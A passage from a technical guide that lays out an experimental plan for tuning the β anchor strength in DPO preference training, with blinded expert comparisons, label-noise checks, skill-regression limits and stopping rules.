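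3. **Retrain the two best.** Train two models with different random seeds at each strength, and save a checkpoint after every eighth of the run. If the best strength was at either end of the range, include a value beyond it.
4. **Collect gold labels.** Have experts compare fresh answers from the two strengths on the first 800 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Each seed answers half the prompts. Choose the weaker anchor only if it wins more than 53.5% of comparisons, which is two standard errors above a tie. Otherwise choose the stronger one, since anchoring too weakly is usually the worse mistake in DPO.
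5. **Simulate bad labels.** Repeat the chosen run with 20% of the labels flipped, and again with every label assigned at random. Random labels are the counterpart of a drug with no effect. They contain no preference to learn, so the ideal policy is the reference itself, and any loss of quality shows how much damage the anchor lets noise do.
6. **Run the final test.** Have experts compare the chosen model with the reference on the 800 unused prompts.

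The plan takes seven training runs and 1,600 expert comparisons, whereas a sweep of six strengths with two seeds each would take 12 runs. Eight hundred comparisons give about an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Results for each group of 400 are less precise, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

The developer should also test skills that the preference data do not cover, such as maths, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and check whether repeated samples have become too alike. A reasonable limit is a drop of three points from the reference on any skill. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, if one answer in ten changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the change in score is about 0.9 points, so a model that had lost no ability would rarely exceed the limit by chance. The HyPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which lost 4.5 points, would have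 failed this test, while the DPO version, which lost 1.3, would have passed.

The developer should decide how to respond to each result before seeing any of them:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The model improves only where the reference margin is positive | Try a β one-third as large |
| The model improves where the margin is negative but gets worse elsewhere | Try a β three times as large |
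| A skill drops by more than three points | Raise β, or add training examples of that skill |
| Random labels make the model clearly worse than the reference | Raise β or train for fewer steps |
| Flipped labels cause a large loss of quality | Recheck the labels, and raise β if they are unreliable |

The stopping rule has two parts. Within a run, training ends when the fine-tuned model's win rate against the reference, as scored by the judge model, has been more than 3.5 points below its best for two checkpoints in a row, or when the loss on any skill exceeds the limit. The developer keeps the best checkpoint that passed the skill tests. The responses in the table allow one more round of training across the whole search before the final test.

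The model passes that test if it wins more than 53.5% of comparisons overall and at least half in each group. If it fails, the developer keeps the reference or starts again with new test prompts. Choosing the best of five equally good models on 800 prompts would exaggerate the chosen model's win rate by up to about two percentage points, and reusing the final test prompts would reintroduce that bias.
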